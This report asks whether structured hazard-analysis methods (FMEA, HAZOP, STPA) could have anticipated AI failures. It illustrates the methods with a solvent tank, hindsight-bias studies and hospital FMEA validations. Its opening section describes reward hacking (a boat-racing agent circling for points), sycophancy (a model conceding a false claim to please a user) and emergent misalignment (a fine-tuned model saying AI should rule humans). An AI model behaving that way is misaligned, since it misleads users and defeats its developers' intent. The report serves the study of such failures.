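# Could structured hazard methods have anticipated specification gaming and goal misgeneralization?

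## The four failures and the three hazard methods

In hazard analysis, safety engineers work out how a system could cause harm before it does. They use written procedures that each produce a list of possible failures, their causes and, usually, safeguards against them. Three such procedures are failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA), the hazard and operability study (HAZOP) and System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA). *Hazard analysis methods of digital I&C systems* (Teikari, 2014), a review for the nuclear industry, dates FMEA to the 1950s, HAZOP to the 1960s and STPA to 2002. FMEA came out of work on mechanical and electrical equipment, HAZOP out of the chemical industry, and STPA out of research on accidents in complex systems that rely on software.

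Over roughly the past decade, researchers have described a number of failures in trained AI systems, including four now commonly called specification gaming, goal misgeneralization, sycophancy and emergent misalignment. Nobody designed the three hazard methods for such systems, but engineers do apply them well outside their original fields, including to software. It is therefore reasonable to ask whether a team that had used one of these methods beforehand would have listed the four failures.

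### The four failures

All four failures occur in neural networks, programs whose behaviour depends on a very large set of numbers adjusted during training rather than on rules that a programmer wrote. In reinforcement learning, the network acts, a scoring rule returns a number (the reward), and the training procedure adjusts the network towards behaviour that earned more reward. Designers can rarely score what they want directly, so they score a proxy, a measurable quantity that stands in for it.

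Specification gaming means satisfying the stated objective without achieving what its designers intended. It is usually called reward hacking when the objective is a training reward. In the standard example, from 2016, OpenAI researchers trained a program to play a boat-racing video game and rewarded it for points, assuming that a higher score would go along with finishing the race. The boat circled in a lagoon, repeatedly hit the same reappearing targets, and never finished. Researchers evolving simulated creatures had seen the same pattern in the 1990s.

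In goal misgeneralization, the training objective is correct, and the failure appears only in new situations, where the system competently pursues a different goal. Researchers demonstrated this in 2021 with a platform game. They rewarded the program for reaching a coin, which was at the far right of every training level. When they moved the coin, the program jumped over the obstacles as skilfully as before, but went past the coin and ran to the right-hand wall. The reward was correct, but the training levels gave no way to distinguish "get the coin" from "go right".

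Sycophancy is a language model's tendency to agree with or flatter users at the expense of accuracy. For example, a model correctly tells a user that the capital of Australia is Canberra, but when the user replies that it is surely Sydney, the model apologizes and agrees. One suspected cause is how developers train chatbots. Human raters compare pairs of answers, a second network learns to predict which answer people will prefer, and its predictions serve as the reward. This reward uses approval as a proxy for accuracy, so some sycophancy is also specification gaming. Researchers at the AI company Anthropic first measured sycophancy systematically in late 2022.

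Emergent misalignment is broad harmful behaviour that appears after a model is trained on a narrow task that does not require it. This training is usually fine-tuning, in which a developer trains a finished model further on a much smaller set of examples. In February 2025, researchers reported that they had fine-tuned a chat model to write code with hidden security holes. When asked questions unrelated to code, the model sometimes gave dangerous advice or declared that AI should rule over humans.

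### A tank with a level controller

The three hazard methods are easiest to compare on a simpler system, such as a ten-metre-high steel tank that holds a flammable solvent. A pipe feeds the tank through an inlet valve, and a pump at the bottom draws solvent off for use elsewhere in the plant. A sensor at the base measures the liquid's pressure and converts it into a height. A controller reads the height, opens the inlet valve when it falls below six metres and shuts the valve when it reaches eight. An operator in a control room sees the same reading on a screen, and there is no separate alarm.

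### HAZOP

A HAZOP team works from a drawing. For a process plant, this is the piping and instrumentation diagram, which shows the vessels, pipes, valves and instruments. The team divides it into nodes, sections small enough to discuss one at a time. The New South Wales Department of Planning's *HAZOP Guidelines* (2011), issued for developers of hazardous plants, describe the order of work. The designer explains the node's design intent, meaning its purpose and the conditions under which it should run. The team then combines a parameter, such as flow, pressure, temperature or level, with a guideword. The seven classic guidewords are "no", "more", "less", "as well as", "part of", "reverse" and "other than". Combining "more" with "flow" gives the deviation "more flow", a departure from the design intent.

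For each deviation, the team members look for causes, then consequences, then safeguards already in the design. If they judge the safeguards insufficient, the secretary records the problem and the name of the person responsible for dealing with it. The team leaves solutions for later, because the meeting is for finding problems and stopping to redesign a valve would keep them from finishing the drawing. After the last guideword, the team marks the line as finished and starts on the next.

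Some combinations of guideword and parameter are meaningless, and practitioners keep tables of the meaningful ones. Borrelli's *HAZOP* (2015) lists four common deviations for level (high, low, none and wrong) but only two for temperature.

The New South Wales Department of Planning recommends a team of about five to eight people. The chair should know the method well and be independent of the plant's operator. For a new chemical plant, the others might be the design, process, electrical and instrument engineers and the plant's future manager. At least one member needs the authority to approve costly changes. If the study runs over several days, sessions should last half a day at most, since the work becomes tedious. These details matter because the guidewords only prompt a discussion, and the results depend on who takes part.

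On the tank, with the feed line and vessel as one node, the minutes might contain the following rows.

| Deviation | Cause | Consequence | Existing safeguard | Recommendation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High level | Sensor sticks at a low reading; inlet valve jams open | Solvent overflows and may ignite | Operator's screen, which depends on the same sensor | High-level alarm with its own sensor |
| Low level | Supply stops | Outlet pump runs dry | Operator's screen | Automatic pump stop on low flow |
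| Reverse flow | Supply pressure drops | Solvent drains back into the supply line | None | Non-return valve |
| Other than the intended liquid | Wrong delivery | Contamination | Delivery papers | Sample before filling |

The worked example in the Australian guidelines, an invented refinery that recovers kerosene from waste solvent, has an entry much like the first row. A fault in the level controller lets the liquid in a distillation column rise until it floods a pipe, and the team recommends a high-level alarm independent of the controller. The team also recommends a low-level alarm, but decides it need not be independent because the worst outcome of a low level is lost production.

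According to the guidelines, the guidewords ensure that the questions "explore every conceivable way" in which operation could deviate from the design intention. This covers only deviations, which a team identifies by comparing behaviour with the intention. If the designer set the upper limit at eight metres and that is too high for the tank, a tank that fills to exactly eight metres does not deviate from the intention. A good engineer in the meeting may well notice the mistake, but no guideword prompts the team to look for it.

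Adaptations of HAZOP for software keep the same reference point. Teikari describes a version by J. D. Lawrence that replaces the physical parameters with qualities such as accuracy, capacity and robustness, and the guidewords with short phrases such as "function executes when trigger conditions are not satisfied". Many of these phrases compare the program with its specification. Practitioners know that the specification itself may be faulty. The New South Wales Department of Planning lists inadequately specified requirements first among the ways computer-based safety systems become dangerous, and recommends a separate study of complex control systems, sometimes called a CHAZOP.

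### FMEA

In an FMEA, the team first lists the parts of a product or the steps of a process, along with the function of each. It then lists the failure modes of each, which are the ways it can fail to perform its function, and works out how each failure mode would affect the rest of the system. The team enters all of this in a worksheet, with corrective actions at the end. Teikari includes causes in the worksheet, but the New South Wales Department of Planning describes a version in which the team does not specifically consider why a part failed and must instead trace the consequences of any failure that can occur.

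Many teams then rank the rows with a risk priority number. They rate each failure mode for severity, occurrence and detectability, commonly on scales from 1 to 10, and multiply:

risk priority number = severity × occurrence × detectability

A high rating is bad on all three scales, so a 10 for detectability means that the failure will almost certainly escape notice until it does damage. The product runs from 1 to 1,000. For the tank, with invented but plausible ratings:

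| Part and function | Failure mode | Effect | Severity | Occurrence | Detectability | Risk priority number |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sensor: report the level | Sticks at last reading | Overflow | 9 | 3 | 8 | 216 |
| Inlet valve: stop the feed | Jams open | Overflow | 9 | 2 | 3 | 54 |
| Controller: command the valve | Loses power, valve springs shut | Tank empties, pump damage | 4 | 3 | 2 | 24 |

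The first two failures have the same effect and differ mainly in how easily the operator would notice them. With a jammed valve, the screen shows the level climbing past eight metres, whereas with a stuck sensor it shows a steady, normal level while the tank fills. If the team adds an independent high-level alarm and lowers the stuck sensor's detectability rating from 8 to 3, the product becomes 9 × 3 × 3 = 81. The overflow would be just as severe and the sensor would stick just as often, but somebody would probably find out in time. Critics object to multiplying ratings that are only ranks, but FMEA does not depend on the product; Teikari treats the method as mainly qualitative.

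FMEA has two limits that matter for software, and so for AI. First, the team considers failures one at a time. The New South Wales Department of Planning considers FMEA good at finding single failures that play a large part in an accident but ineffective at finding combinations of failures. Second, the team has to supply the failure modes itself. For a valve, it can draw on manufacturers' data and decades of experience. For software components, Teikari writes, the failure modes are generally unknown, and FMEA offers no guidance for finding them, so the team has to rely on what its experts can think of. The team can always list "produces a wrong output", but that entry is too general to help anyone know what to look for.

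### STPA

STPA is based on a different account of accidents. In their handbook for the method, Leveson and Thomas (2018) say that accidents happen when the people and devices controlling a process fail to keep it within safe limits, which can happen even when every part works. One of their examples is the Mars Polar Lander, a spacecraft that used engines to slow its descent. Its software had to shut the engines down when sensors on the landing legs reported touchdown. The sensors also produced false signals as the legs unfolded. Engineers expected these signals, but the software requirements did not include them. The software shut the engines down about 40 metres above the surface, although the sensors had behaved as expected and the software had followed its requirements.

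The method has four steps.

First, the analysts agree on the losses, the outcomes that the people responsible for the system want to prevent. *Introduction to STPA* (Thomas, 2020) includes losses other than injury, such as a drug pump failing to relieve a patient's pain and the disclosure of hospital records. From the losses the analysts derive hazards, states of the system that lead to a loss under bad enough conditions. For the tank, the losses might be (L-1) death or injury, (L-2) damage to the plant and (L-3) interrupted production. The hazards would then be (H-1) solvent escapes from the tank, which can cause L-1 and L-2 if there is a spark nearby, and (H-2) the tank cannot supply the pump, which can cause L-2 and L-3. Neither hazard names a part of the system. Leveson and Thomas insist on this because a hazard such as "sensor failure" would steer the analysts towards one cause and away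 from the rest. They also advise keeping the list to about seven to ten entries and restating each hazard as a constraint, such as "solvent must not escape from the tank".

Next, the analysts draw the control structure, a diagram showing who or what commands what and what information comes back. The tank and its valve are at the bottom of the diagram. The automatic controller is above them, sending commands to fill and receiving the level reading. The operator is above the controller and can change its limits or override it. The site manager is above the operator, and sets production targets and receives reports. Each controller acts on a process model, which is its picture of the process. The automatic controller's model is a single number, the level, while the operator's is whatever he or she believes about the tank.

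In the third step the analysts go through every command and look for unsafe control actions. A command can lead to a hazard in four ways, which for the command "fill" might read:

- Withheld: the controller does not command filling while the level is below six metres and the pump is drawing solvent [H-2].
- Given: the controller commands filling while a maintenance crew has the drain open [H-1].
- Mistimed: the controller commands filling only after the level has dropped below the pump intake [H-2].
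- Kept up for the wrong length of time: the controller goes on commanding filling after the level has passed eight metres [H-1].

Each entry has to state its context, since filling a tank is not dangerous in itself. Leveson and Thomas call the four types provably complete, but the proof covers only the ways a command can be wrong. The analysts have to supply the contexts, and a team that never thinks of the maintenance crew will leave out the second entry.

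Entries stay on the list even if a safeguard already exists. Leveson and Thomas argue that the safeguard may not work in the worst case, and that nobody would design a controller to give the unsafe command just because a backup exists. A HAZOP team, by contrast, may take no further action once it judges the safeguards adequate.

The fourth step supplies the causes. A loss scenario is the chain of causes that leads to an unsafe control action or directly to a hazard. Some scenarios explain why a controller would give the wrong command. The others explain how a correct command could fail to take effect, for instance because the inlet valve has jammed. For the last entry above, a stuck sensor is one obvious scenario. There are others in which nothing breaks. The operator may have raised the limit for an unusually large delivery and not lowered it again. Or the plant may have changed to a lighter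 solvent. The sensor measures pressure, and pressure depends on density as well as on height:

indicated level = true level × (actual density ÷ density assumed in calibration)

Suppose technicians calibrated the sensor for a liquid of 900 kilograms per cubic metre, and the new solvent has a density of 700. When the tank is full at ten metres, the sensor reads 10 × 700 ÷ 900, or about 7.8 metres. The controller shuts the valve only at an indicated eight metres, so it keeps filling the tank while solvent runs down the outside. The sensor works and the controller follows its program, but the tank overflows because pressure was a proxy for level and the new solvent changed the relation between the two.

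### Parts, deviations and control loops

The lighter solvent example shows fairly well how the methods' starting points differ. An FMEA starts from parts, so the sensor has a row and an analyst could enter "reads low" as a failure mode. But the analyst would have to think of the change of solvent unaided, because the sensor is not defective. A HAZOP starts from deviations, and "other than the intended liquid" is a standard prompt, so the team would consider a new solvent. They would find the overflow if their instrument engineer remembered how the sensor works. An STPA starts from losses and control loops, so the analysts already have "goes on filling past eight metres" on their list and have to explain how the controller's level reading could be wrong. All three methods need someone who knows that the sensor infers height from pressure.

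The methods also differ in the people, expertise and design detail they need to start. Teikari lists a minimum team of four people for FMEA and HAZOP and one for STPA, but rates the expertise required as high for STPA and medium for the other two. HAZOP needs a nearly final design with up-to-date drawings, whereas STPA can start from a rough sketch. Leveson and Thomas recommend starting STPA that early so that the results can shape the design.

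A real tank overflow shows another difference between the methods. On 11 December 2005, staff at the Buncefield oil depot in England were filling Tank 912 with fuel. According to the University of Michigan's *Safety Module 2* (2021), the automatic gauge stopped registering the level, so its alarms stayed silent. An independent high-level switch should then have stopped the filling, but it failed too. Fuel poured over the top and formed a vapour cloud, and an explosion and fire followed. The switch was nearly the same safeguard as the one recommended in the HAZOP table above. An FMEA would have given the gauge and the switch a row each, and an analyst working on either row would normally have assumed that the other device worked. An STPA analyst would have kept the overfilling entry open despite the switch, and had reason to look for anything that could disable both devices at once.

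MIT OpenCourseWare hosts a report on another overflow, in which the alarm worked. At 09:37 the high-level alarm for Tank 731 sounded in the control room, and the operator acknowledged it. About a minute and a half later someone disabled it. The tank appears to have been overflowing by 09:50. An FMEA row for the alarm would not have captured this, since the alarm performed its function. A HAZOP team would have reached "high level" and found the alarm listed as a safeguard. The Australian guidelines tell teams to consider inappropriate action by operators, so a careful team might also have asked who could switch the alarm off. STPA treats the operator as a controller, and "operator disables the alarm while the level is rising" is an unsafe control action of the second type, which the analyst has to consider if the command to disable the alarm is in the diagram.

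## What it would mean to have anticipated a failure

People asked which method would have caught the problem only after both of the real tanks described above had overflowed. This makes the question too easy, because someone who knows how an accident happened can nearly always find an entry in a hazard list that seems to describe it. The same is true of the boat that circled in the lagoon. Whether a method would have anticipated such a failure depends partly on how specific an entry must be to count, and partly on how much the person matching entries to the failure already knows.

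### Four grades of anticipation

This report introduces the scale below, which is not an established scale in the safety literature. The grade applies to the entry on a list that best matches the failure. The examples use the tank from the previous section, which overflows after a change to a lighter solvent.

| Grade | What the list contains | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Nothing that covers the failure | Entries on fire and pump damage only |
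| 1 | A general entry | "The level reading may be wrong" |
| 2 | The mechanism | "With a solvent lighter than the calibration liquid, the sensor reads low and the controller overfills the tank" |
| 3 | The mechanism, tied to a test or safeguard | The same entry, plus "recalibrate the sensor at every change of solvent" |

If a team had carried out a HAZOP on the boat-racing program in 2016 and applied the guideword "other than" to the parameter "output", it would have recorded the entry "the output may be other than intended". The circling boat fits that entry, but so do a boat that never leaves the starting line, a boat that rams the harbour wall and a program that crashes. The team would have written the same words whatever the program did, so the entry earns grade 1.

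For grade 2, the team would have needed a prediction like "the boat may keep hitting targets that reappear and never finish, because points do not depend on finishing". An engineer could then check in the game whether targets reappear. Grade 3 also requires a safeguard, such as plotting completed laps beside the score during training and stopping if only the score rises.

The line between grades 1 and 2 will sometimes be debatable. A rough test is whether a reader could say in advance which observations would count as the failure.

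Grade 3 does not mean that the safeguard works, as the failed high-level switch at Buncefield shows.

### Hindsight bias

Hindsight bias is the tendency to see an outcome as more predictable after learning that it happened. *Hindsight ≠ foresight* (Fischhoff, 2003, reprinted from 1975) describes three experiments on the bias with students at two Israeli universities.

In the first experiment, students read a passage of about 150 words on an event they were unlikely to know. One passage, on the war that began in 1814 between the British and the Gurkhas of Nepal, contained facts in favour of each side. The Gurkhas had only about 12,000 men, but the country suited their raids. One group of students then estimated the probability of a British victory, a Gurkha victory, a stalemate with a peace settlement and a stalemate without one. Four other groups made the same estimates after reading an extra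 sentence that presented one of the four outcomes as the real one. Each of these groups read a different outcome, so three of the four read something false.

Among the English-speaking students, those who had read no outcome put the probability of a British victory at 33.8% on average, while those who had read that the British won put it at 57.2%. False reports had a similar effect. Students who had read that the Gurkhas won put the probability of that outcome at 38.4%, compared with 21.3% among those who had read no outcome. Fischhoff ran the experiment six times, using four events, which gave him 24 such comparisons. In all 24, the students who had read an outcome rated it as more likely, by 10.8 percentage points on average. In terms of odds, the effect was larger for outcomes that had seemed unlikely beforehand, which suggests that people reconstructing a surprising failure are especially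 prone to overestimate how likely it was.

Knowing the outcome changed which facts looked like warning signs. The students also rated the relevance of each fact in the passage on a seven-point scale. One fact was that the British officers learned caution only after sharp reverses. In a Hebrew-speaking group, students who had read no outcome rated this fact 4.28 on average, those who believed that the British had won rated it 5.78, and those who believed that the Gurkhas had won rated it 4.11.

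Fischhoff concedes that raising one's estimate after learning an outcome can be reasonable, because the outcome is evidence about how such events tend to go. This defence does not cover his other two experiments. In the second, 80 students read an outcome and were asked to answer as if they had not. They still rated that outcome 9.2 points higher, on average, than students who had not known it. In the third, 94 students guessed the answers of other students who had not known what happened. Those who had read an outcome guessed 8.7 points higher for it than those who had read none. Neither figure differed significantly from the 10.8 points in the first experiment.

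Attempts to replicate the work have had mixed results. FORRT's *Hindsight is not equal to foresight*, an entry in an online atlas of replications, lists three. Chen and colleagues succeeded in 2021 with 890 participants, finding a difference of 0.60 standard deviations, but the atlas lists two smaller projects, reported in 2024 and 2025, as failures. Another entry, *On the psychology of experimental surprises*, covers a related 1977 experiment on how people judge research findings once they know them. Chen and colleagues also replicated that experiment, with 608 participants and a difference of 0.40 standard deviations. It is the closer parallel here, since most of the known AI failures are research findings. The size of the bias is uncertain, but it would be unwise to plan a reconstruction as if it were zero.

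### Where hindsight enters a hazard analysis

A retrospective hazard analysis resembles the third experiment. The analyst tries to write what an engineering team that didn't know the outcome would have written, and has to make several choices for the team.

STPA begins with a list of losses to prevent. For the boat race, an analyst who knows what happened might list "the program scores highly without racing". That already describes the failure, so the analyst can hardly miss it in the remaining steps. A developer in 2016 might just as well have listed "the program fails to learn" or "training uses up the computing budget".

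The analyst also has to decide what counts as part of the system. Engineers who took the video game as given would have examined the learning program but not the scoring rule. Emergent misalignment makes this choice harder. A team checking a model after fine-tuning on code would naturally have looked at the code, but would have needed some knowledge of the result to think of checking the model's views on whether AI should rule over humans.

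In a HAZOP, choosing the right parameter can be most of what it takes to identify a failure. Speed, heading and position are obvious parameters for a boat. The guideword "less" applied to "laps per thousand points" describes the boat's behavior in the lagoon almost perfectly, but nobody would choose that parameter unless they already suspected that the boat could score points without completing laps.

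Finally, somebody has to decide which entries match the failure. A reader who has seen the video may think "Boat leaves the intended route" describes the lagoon, while one who has not may think it refers to steering errors. Fischhoff's students changed their relevance ratings in much the same way. Even careful raters can disagree about such matches.

### The cost of false alarms

A HAZOP of a moderately complex system might have 10 nodes, 6 parameters and the 7 classic guidewords:

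10 × 6 × 7 = 420 deviations

A team would strike out the meaningless combinations, but many of the rest would have more than one cause, so 420 rows is a reasonable estimate. At five minutes a row, the discussion would take 35 hours, or ten half-day sessions of three and a half hours.

The failure that later occurs may well be fully described on this list, say in row 287, but the engineers still have to pick it out. If they can build tests for only 20 of the 420 rows and have no way to rank them, the chance that they test row 287 is 20 ÷ 420, or a little under 5%. A ranking helps if the ratings behind it are sound. But engineers who have never seen a failure will tend to give it a low occurrence rating, which lowers its risk priority number in an FMEA. Ratings of 6 for severity, 1 for occurrence and 8 for detectability multiply to only 48 out of a possible 1,000.

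Two measures from information retrieval describe the trade-off:

recall = failures that occurred and were on the list ÷ all failures that occurred

precision = entries that matched a failure that occurred ÷ all entries on the list

If five failures occur and the list of 420 entries contains four of them, in one row each, its recall is 4 ÷ 5, or 80%, and its precision is 4 ÷ 420, or about 1%. A list of 20 entries that contains two of the five failures has a recall of 40% and a precision of 10%. Which list is better depends on how much work it takes to check an entry and how much harm a missed failure does. The long list may be worth the time for a nuclear plant, but a small software team would probably not finish reading it.

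Recall and precision are useless without the grades. A list whose only entry is "the output may be other than intended" has 100% recall, and it also has 100% precision once anything goes wrong. So only matches of grade 2 or 3 should count.

Even then, precision is hard to measure, because an entry that has not come true may yet do so. A failure with a 1% chance of occurring each year has about a 90% chance of not occurring in ten years (0.99^10), and the team that listed it was not wrong. Safeguards can also make a correct entry look like a false alarm. If the team lists "reverse flow" and the plant fits a non-return valve, the solvent never drains back into the supply line. The precision measured at any date is therefore a minimum. Recall is also hard to measure, because its denominator includes only the failures that people have noticed so far.

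### Predictions made without seeing the results

Nuclear engineers have run a test that avoids most of the hindsight problem. They use human reliability analysis (HRA) to estimate how likely a control-room crew is to fail at a task in an emergency, and why. Many HRA methods exist, and regulators wanted to know how well they predict what crews do. The U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *The International HRA Empirical Study* (2014) is the final report of a comparison that began with simulator sessions in late 2006.

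Fourteen three-person crews of licensed operators each faced two kinds of emergency, in a simple and a complex version, in a full-scale reactor simulator at Halden in Norway. Thirteen teams of analysts submitted fourteen analyses predicting how the crews would perform on fifteen defined failure events. One such event was failing to find and isolate a leaking steam generator, a vessel in which heat from the reactor's water boils a separate supply of water.

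The organizers limited what each group knew. The crews did not know the scenarios beforehand, and the analysts did not see how the crews had performed. The assessors who would compare the predictions with the crews' performance reviewed the predictions before they received any crew results, and the Halden staff analysed the performance without knowing the predictions. According to *An Empirical Study of HRA Methods* (Dang, Bye and colleagues, 2007), the analysts received the scenarios, the relevant emergency procedures, and information on the control room and on the crews' training and work habits. When one team of analysts asked a question, every team got the answer. The analysts submitted their predictions once in their own words and once on a form with a fixed vocabulary of influences on performance, which left less room to be generous when matching predictions to results.

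When a tube broke in a steam generator and radiation alarms sounded, nearly every crew isolated the right generator in time. In the complex version, the radiation indications did not work, and seven of the fourteen crews failed to isolate it in time. Later in that scenario, a relief valve stayed partly open, and the crews had five minutes to order a backup valve shut. The seven crews whose indicator correctly showed the relief valve as open all did so, while the seven whose indicator wrongly showed it as closed all failed.

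In *Assessment of HRA Method Predictions against Operating Crew Performance* (2016), Liao, Forester, Dang and colleagues compared the analysts' estimates with these results. Most teams recognized the hardest events in the tube-rupture scenarios as harder than the rest, but a notable number estimated failure probabilities for those events below the whole range that the crews' results supported. The teams' estimates in these scenarios also differed from one another by a factor of roughly 30 to 100, even without the highest and lowest estimate for each event.

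The analysts did better at describing how crews would get into trouble. According to the U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission, teams that worked out specific ways a crew could fail often predicted what crews did. Teams that rated general influences, such as time pressure or the quality of training, tended to produce less detailed descriptions. But more detailed descriptions did not necessarily lead to better probabilities. For hazard lists, this suggests that naming a mechanism and judging its likelihood are separate skills, and that a team may reach grade 2 and still rank the hazard too low for anyone to act on it.

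The study is a good model for how to keep results away from the people making predictions. But the organizers defined the failure events themselves, so nobody tested whether the analysts would have thought of them, which is the step that matters most for a hazard list. Dang and colleagues did this because most HRA methods do not include a procedure for identifying failure events, and because the assessors would have struggled to compare each team's own definitions with the simulator data. The study also had no group of experts working without a method, so it cannot show how much of the teams' success came from the methods and how much from the analysts' experience.

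The study also had smaller weaknesses. Fourteen crews is a small sample for estimating rare failures, though large for a simulator study. When no crew failed at a task, the plausible range for the failure probability covered about three orders of magnitude. The blinding was also less complete in the second half, because the analysts made their predictions for the second kind of emergency, a loss of the water supply to the steam generators, after discussing crew results from the first. Their estimates then agreed more closely, perhaps because they had learned about the crews, though Liao and colleagues point out that the tasks were also more alike.

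A follow-up in the United States had several teams use the same method, to separate the effect of the method from that of the analysts. All the teams picked the same event as the easiest, but their probabilities for it ranged over about three orders of magnitude, largely because of two outlying estimates.

### Rules for a fair reconstruction

For the four AI failures, nobody can hide the results any longer. A reconstruction can still limit their influence by keeping the following rules.

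- Use only documents from before the failure became known. For the boat race, these would include the rules of the game, the developers' description of the reward and the earlier research on simulated creatures. Fischhoff's second experiment suggests that analysts who simply try to forget the outcome will not manage it. Each entry that names a mechanism should therefore rest on a document from which a team of the period could have learned about it.
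- Fix the losses first, along with the boundary and the parameters. The best source for them is what the developers wrote at the time about what they wanted and what worried them. If the analysis then misses the failure, the analyst may not go back and add a loss that would have caught it.
- Count all the entries. An analyst who presents only the row that came true hides the other 419. The analyst should also write down what an entry must contain to earn grade 2 before looking for matches.
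- Compare the list with what experts foresaw unaided. If specialists with the same documents and the same 35 hours would have named the mechanism anyway, the guidewords added nothing. Where nobody ran such a comparison, researchers' published predictions from the period can stand in for it. They are an imperfect substitute, since the researchers had no time limit and could leave their bad guesses unpublished.

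An analyst who follows all these rules still knows what happened, and that knowledge mostly biases them towards finding the failure. A low grade is therefore stronger evidence than a high one. If an analyst who knows about the lagoon cannot derive the reappearing targets from the guidewords and the 2016 documents, a team working in 2016 probably would not have done so either. A grade of 2 or 3 means that such a team could have found the failure. Finding out whether it would have requires tests in which people fix their predictions before the event.

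## How hazard lists compare with what later went wrong in other fields

Comparing a finished hazard list with a record of what went wrong is one way to test whether analysts would think of a failure unaided. The Halden study did not test this. Hospitals suit this comparison because some carry out FMEAs and also keep databases in which staff report errors and near misses. Four such comparisons come from hospitals in England, the United States and Germany.

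### How many incidents were on the lists

In 2009, two teams of staff from two English teaching hospitals each carried out an FMEA on the use of vancomycin and gentamicin, antibiotics that require blood tests during treatment. Shebl, Franklin and Barber (2012), in *Failure mode and effects analysis outputs*, compared the teams' lists with the incident database of the National Health Service trust that ran both hospitals. The researchers excluded cases beyond the scope of the analysis, such as children and dialysis patients, leaving 22 incidents from January 2006 to January 2009. Thirteen were of types that the teams had listed. Of the other nine, seven were omitted doses, the type that staff had reported most often, and two were cases where the drug chart gave the wrong route for the medicine.

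The other three comparisons come from radiotherapy departments. The work there passes from doctors, who outline the tumour on a scan, to planners, who work out how to aim the beams, to radiographers, who position the patient and deliver the radiation. Yang, Cao and colleagues (2015), in *Validating FMEA output against incident learning data*, examined the planning of stereotactic body radiation therapy, which delivers large doses to a small target. Their team of doctors, physicists and technical staff listed 63 failure modes. Staff in the department had reported 33 near misses in this kind of planning over two and a half years, and 13 of them were not on the list.

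Gilmore and Rowbottom (2021), in *Evaluation of failure modes and effect analysis for routine risk assessment*, did the same for lung cancer treatment at the Clatterbridge Cancer Centre in England. Seven staff members listed 36 failure modes in just under 30 hours of combined work. Over two years, the centre treated 750 lung patients with the technique being assessed, and staff reported 38 incidents, none of which harmed anyone. Thirteen of the 38 incidents did not fit any failure mode on the list.

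*Improving the safety of radiotherapy treatment processes via incident‐driven FMEA feedback loops* (Kornek, Lotter and colleagues, 2024) describes a study at the university hospital in Erlangen, Germany, that started from an existing list of 23 failure modes and collected staff reports for 15 months. Of the 304 reports, 133 described something that had exposed, or could have exposed, a patient to unintended radiation. Ninety-one of these fitted a failure mode on the list.

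| Study | Process | Incidents compared | Incidents of a listed type | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shebl and colleagues | Two antibiotics | 22 | 13 | 59% |
| Yang and colleagues | Planning of stereotactic radiotherapy | 33 | 20 | 61% |
| Gilmore and Rowbottom | Lung radiotherapy | 38 | 25 | 66% |
| Kornek and colleagues | External beam radiotherapy | 133 | 91 | 68% |

The four figures are closer together than is usual for samples this small. For the smallest sample, 13 of 22, a standard 95% confidence interval runs from about 39% to 77%.

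Some of the researchers had a stake in the outcome. Shebl and colleagues declared no competing interests, but they had already questioned the reliability of FMEA. One of Yang's co-authors, E. Ford, had led earlier FMEA studies in radiotherapy. Gilmore led the Clatterbridge team, drafted its list and matched incidents to the entries. Kornek and one colleague have a patent pending on part of the software that collected the Erlangen reports, and one purpose of that software is to find failures missing from an FMEA.

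### How the counting affects recall

In two of the four studies, the incidents happened before anyone wrote the list. The antibiotic teams met in 2009, after the last of the 22 incidents, and Yang and colleagues used historical reports. The teams could therefore have heard about some of the incidents or reported them. Gilmore drew on the centre's old risk assessments for his first draft, so his list also benefited from experience with the service. Only the Erlangen incidents clearly came after the list. Prior knowledge should raise recall, which makes it more significant that neither antibiotic team listed omitted doses, the most frequently reported error with these drugs in the teams' own hospitals.

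Yang and colleagues themselves give a more flattering figure. They write that FMEA failed to identify 17% of actual failure modes. The two percentages use the same 13 missing near misses but different denominators:

share of reported near misses missing from the list = 13 ÷ 33 = 39%

share of all known failures missing from the list = 13 ÷ (63 + 13) = 17%

The second denominator includes 43 listed failure modes that nobody had reported. A team could lower this percentage by adding entries, whether or not those failures happened. The first percentage is the one that matters for anticipation. Kornek and colleagues reverse the study's result by citing it as having identified 13 of the 33 near misses.

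Repeated incidents can distort recall too. In Erlangen, 68 of the 91 matching reports concerned a single failure mode, in which an organ that the radiation should spare was missing from the plan or had the wrong label or outline. Without that entry, the list covers 23 of the remaining 65 reports, or 35%. The effect on near misses is larger, with coverage falling from 17 of 31 to 3 of 17 once the 14 that matched the same entry are removed. Counting kinds of failure instead of reports also gives a lower figure. The matching reports involved 11 listed failure modes, and the staff derived 16 new ones from the reports that did not match, so 11 of 27, or 41%, were on the original list. This figure is rough because one report could lead to several new failure modes. For the antibiotics, counting by kind would favour the teams, since seven of the nine missing incidents were of one kind.

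None of the four studies assessed how specific the matching entries were. Some would earn only grade 1 on the scale of anticipation introduced earlier. Three of the Clatterbridge incidents matched the entry "planner produces undeliverable plan", and Gilmore and Rowbottom point out that such a plan could have many causes, from a wrongly placed beam centre to overly complicated beam shaping. An engineer reading that entry would know the result but not what to check. If only entries that named a mechanism had counted, recall would have been lower, though nobody has calculated by how much.

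Incident databases are also poor records of what goes wrong. Shebl and colleagues cite a comparison in which hospital reporting systems picked up about 6% of the harmful events that reviewers found in patients' records. At Clatterbridge, physicists and radiographers submitted all 38 reports and doctors submitted none. It is hard to say which way this biases recall. Staff may be less likely to report a problem they do not think of as a failure, and a team drawn from the same staff may be less likely to list it. If so, true recall would be lower than measured recall.

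The lists contained fewer false alarms than one might expect. In Erlangen, 11 of the 23 entries came true within 15 months. In Yang's department, about 20 of the 63 did. At Clatterbridge, five entries accounted for 18 of the 25 matching incidents, so at most 12 of the 36 entries can have come true. A precision of a third or a half is far above the 1% of the invented HAZOP in the previous section, but these lists were short and their entries were broad. Any hospital would want to keep some of the entries that did not come true, such as treating the wrong patient.

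### Two groups at the same clinic

If hazard methods reliably produce complete lists, two groups that examine the same process should produce similar lists. Potts, Anderson and colleagues (2014), in *Assessing the validity of prospective hazard analysis methods*, tested this at a London service where pharmacists manage patients on warfarin, a drug that prevents blood clots. One group used the structured what-if technique (SWIFT), a form of guided brainstorming. Like HAZOP, it uses guidewords and prompts, such as "What if the patient list was not obtained?" The other group used healthcare FMEA, a version adapted for hospitals. Each group had three pharmacists, an administrator and a software developer, none of whom had used such methods. The same facilitators led both workshops on the same day, using the same diagram of the clinic's tasks. The SWIFT workshop took two hours and the FMEA workshop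 took six, including lunch.

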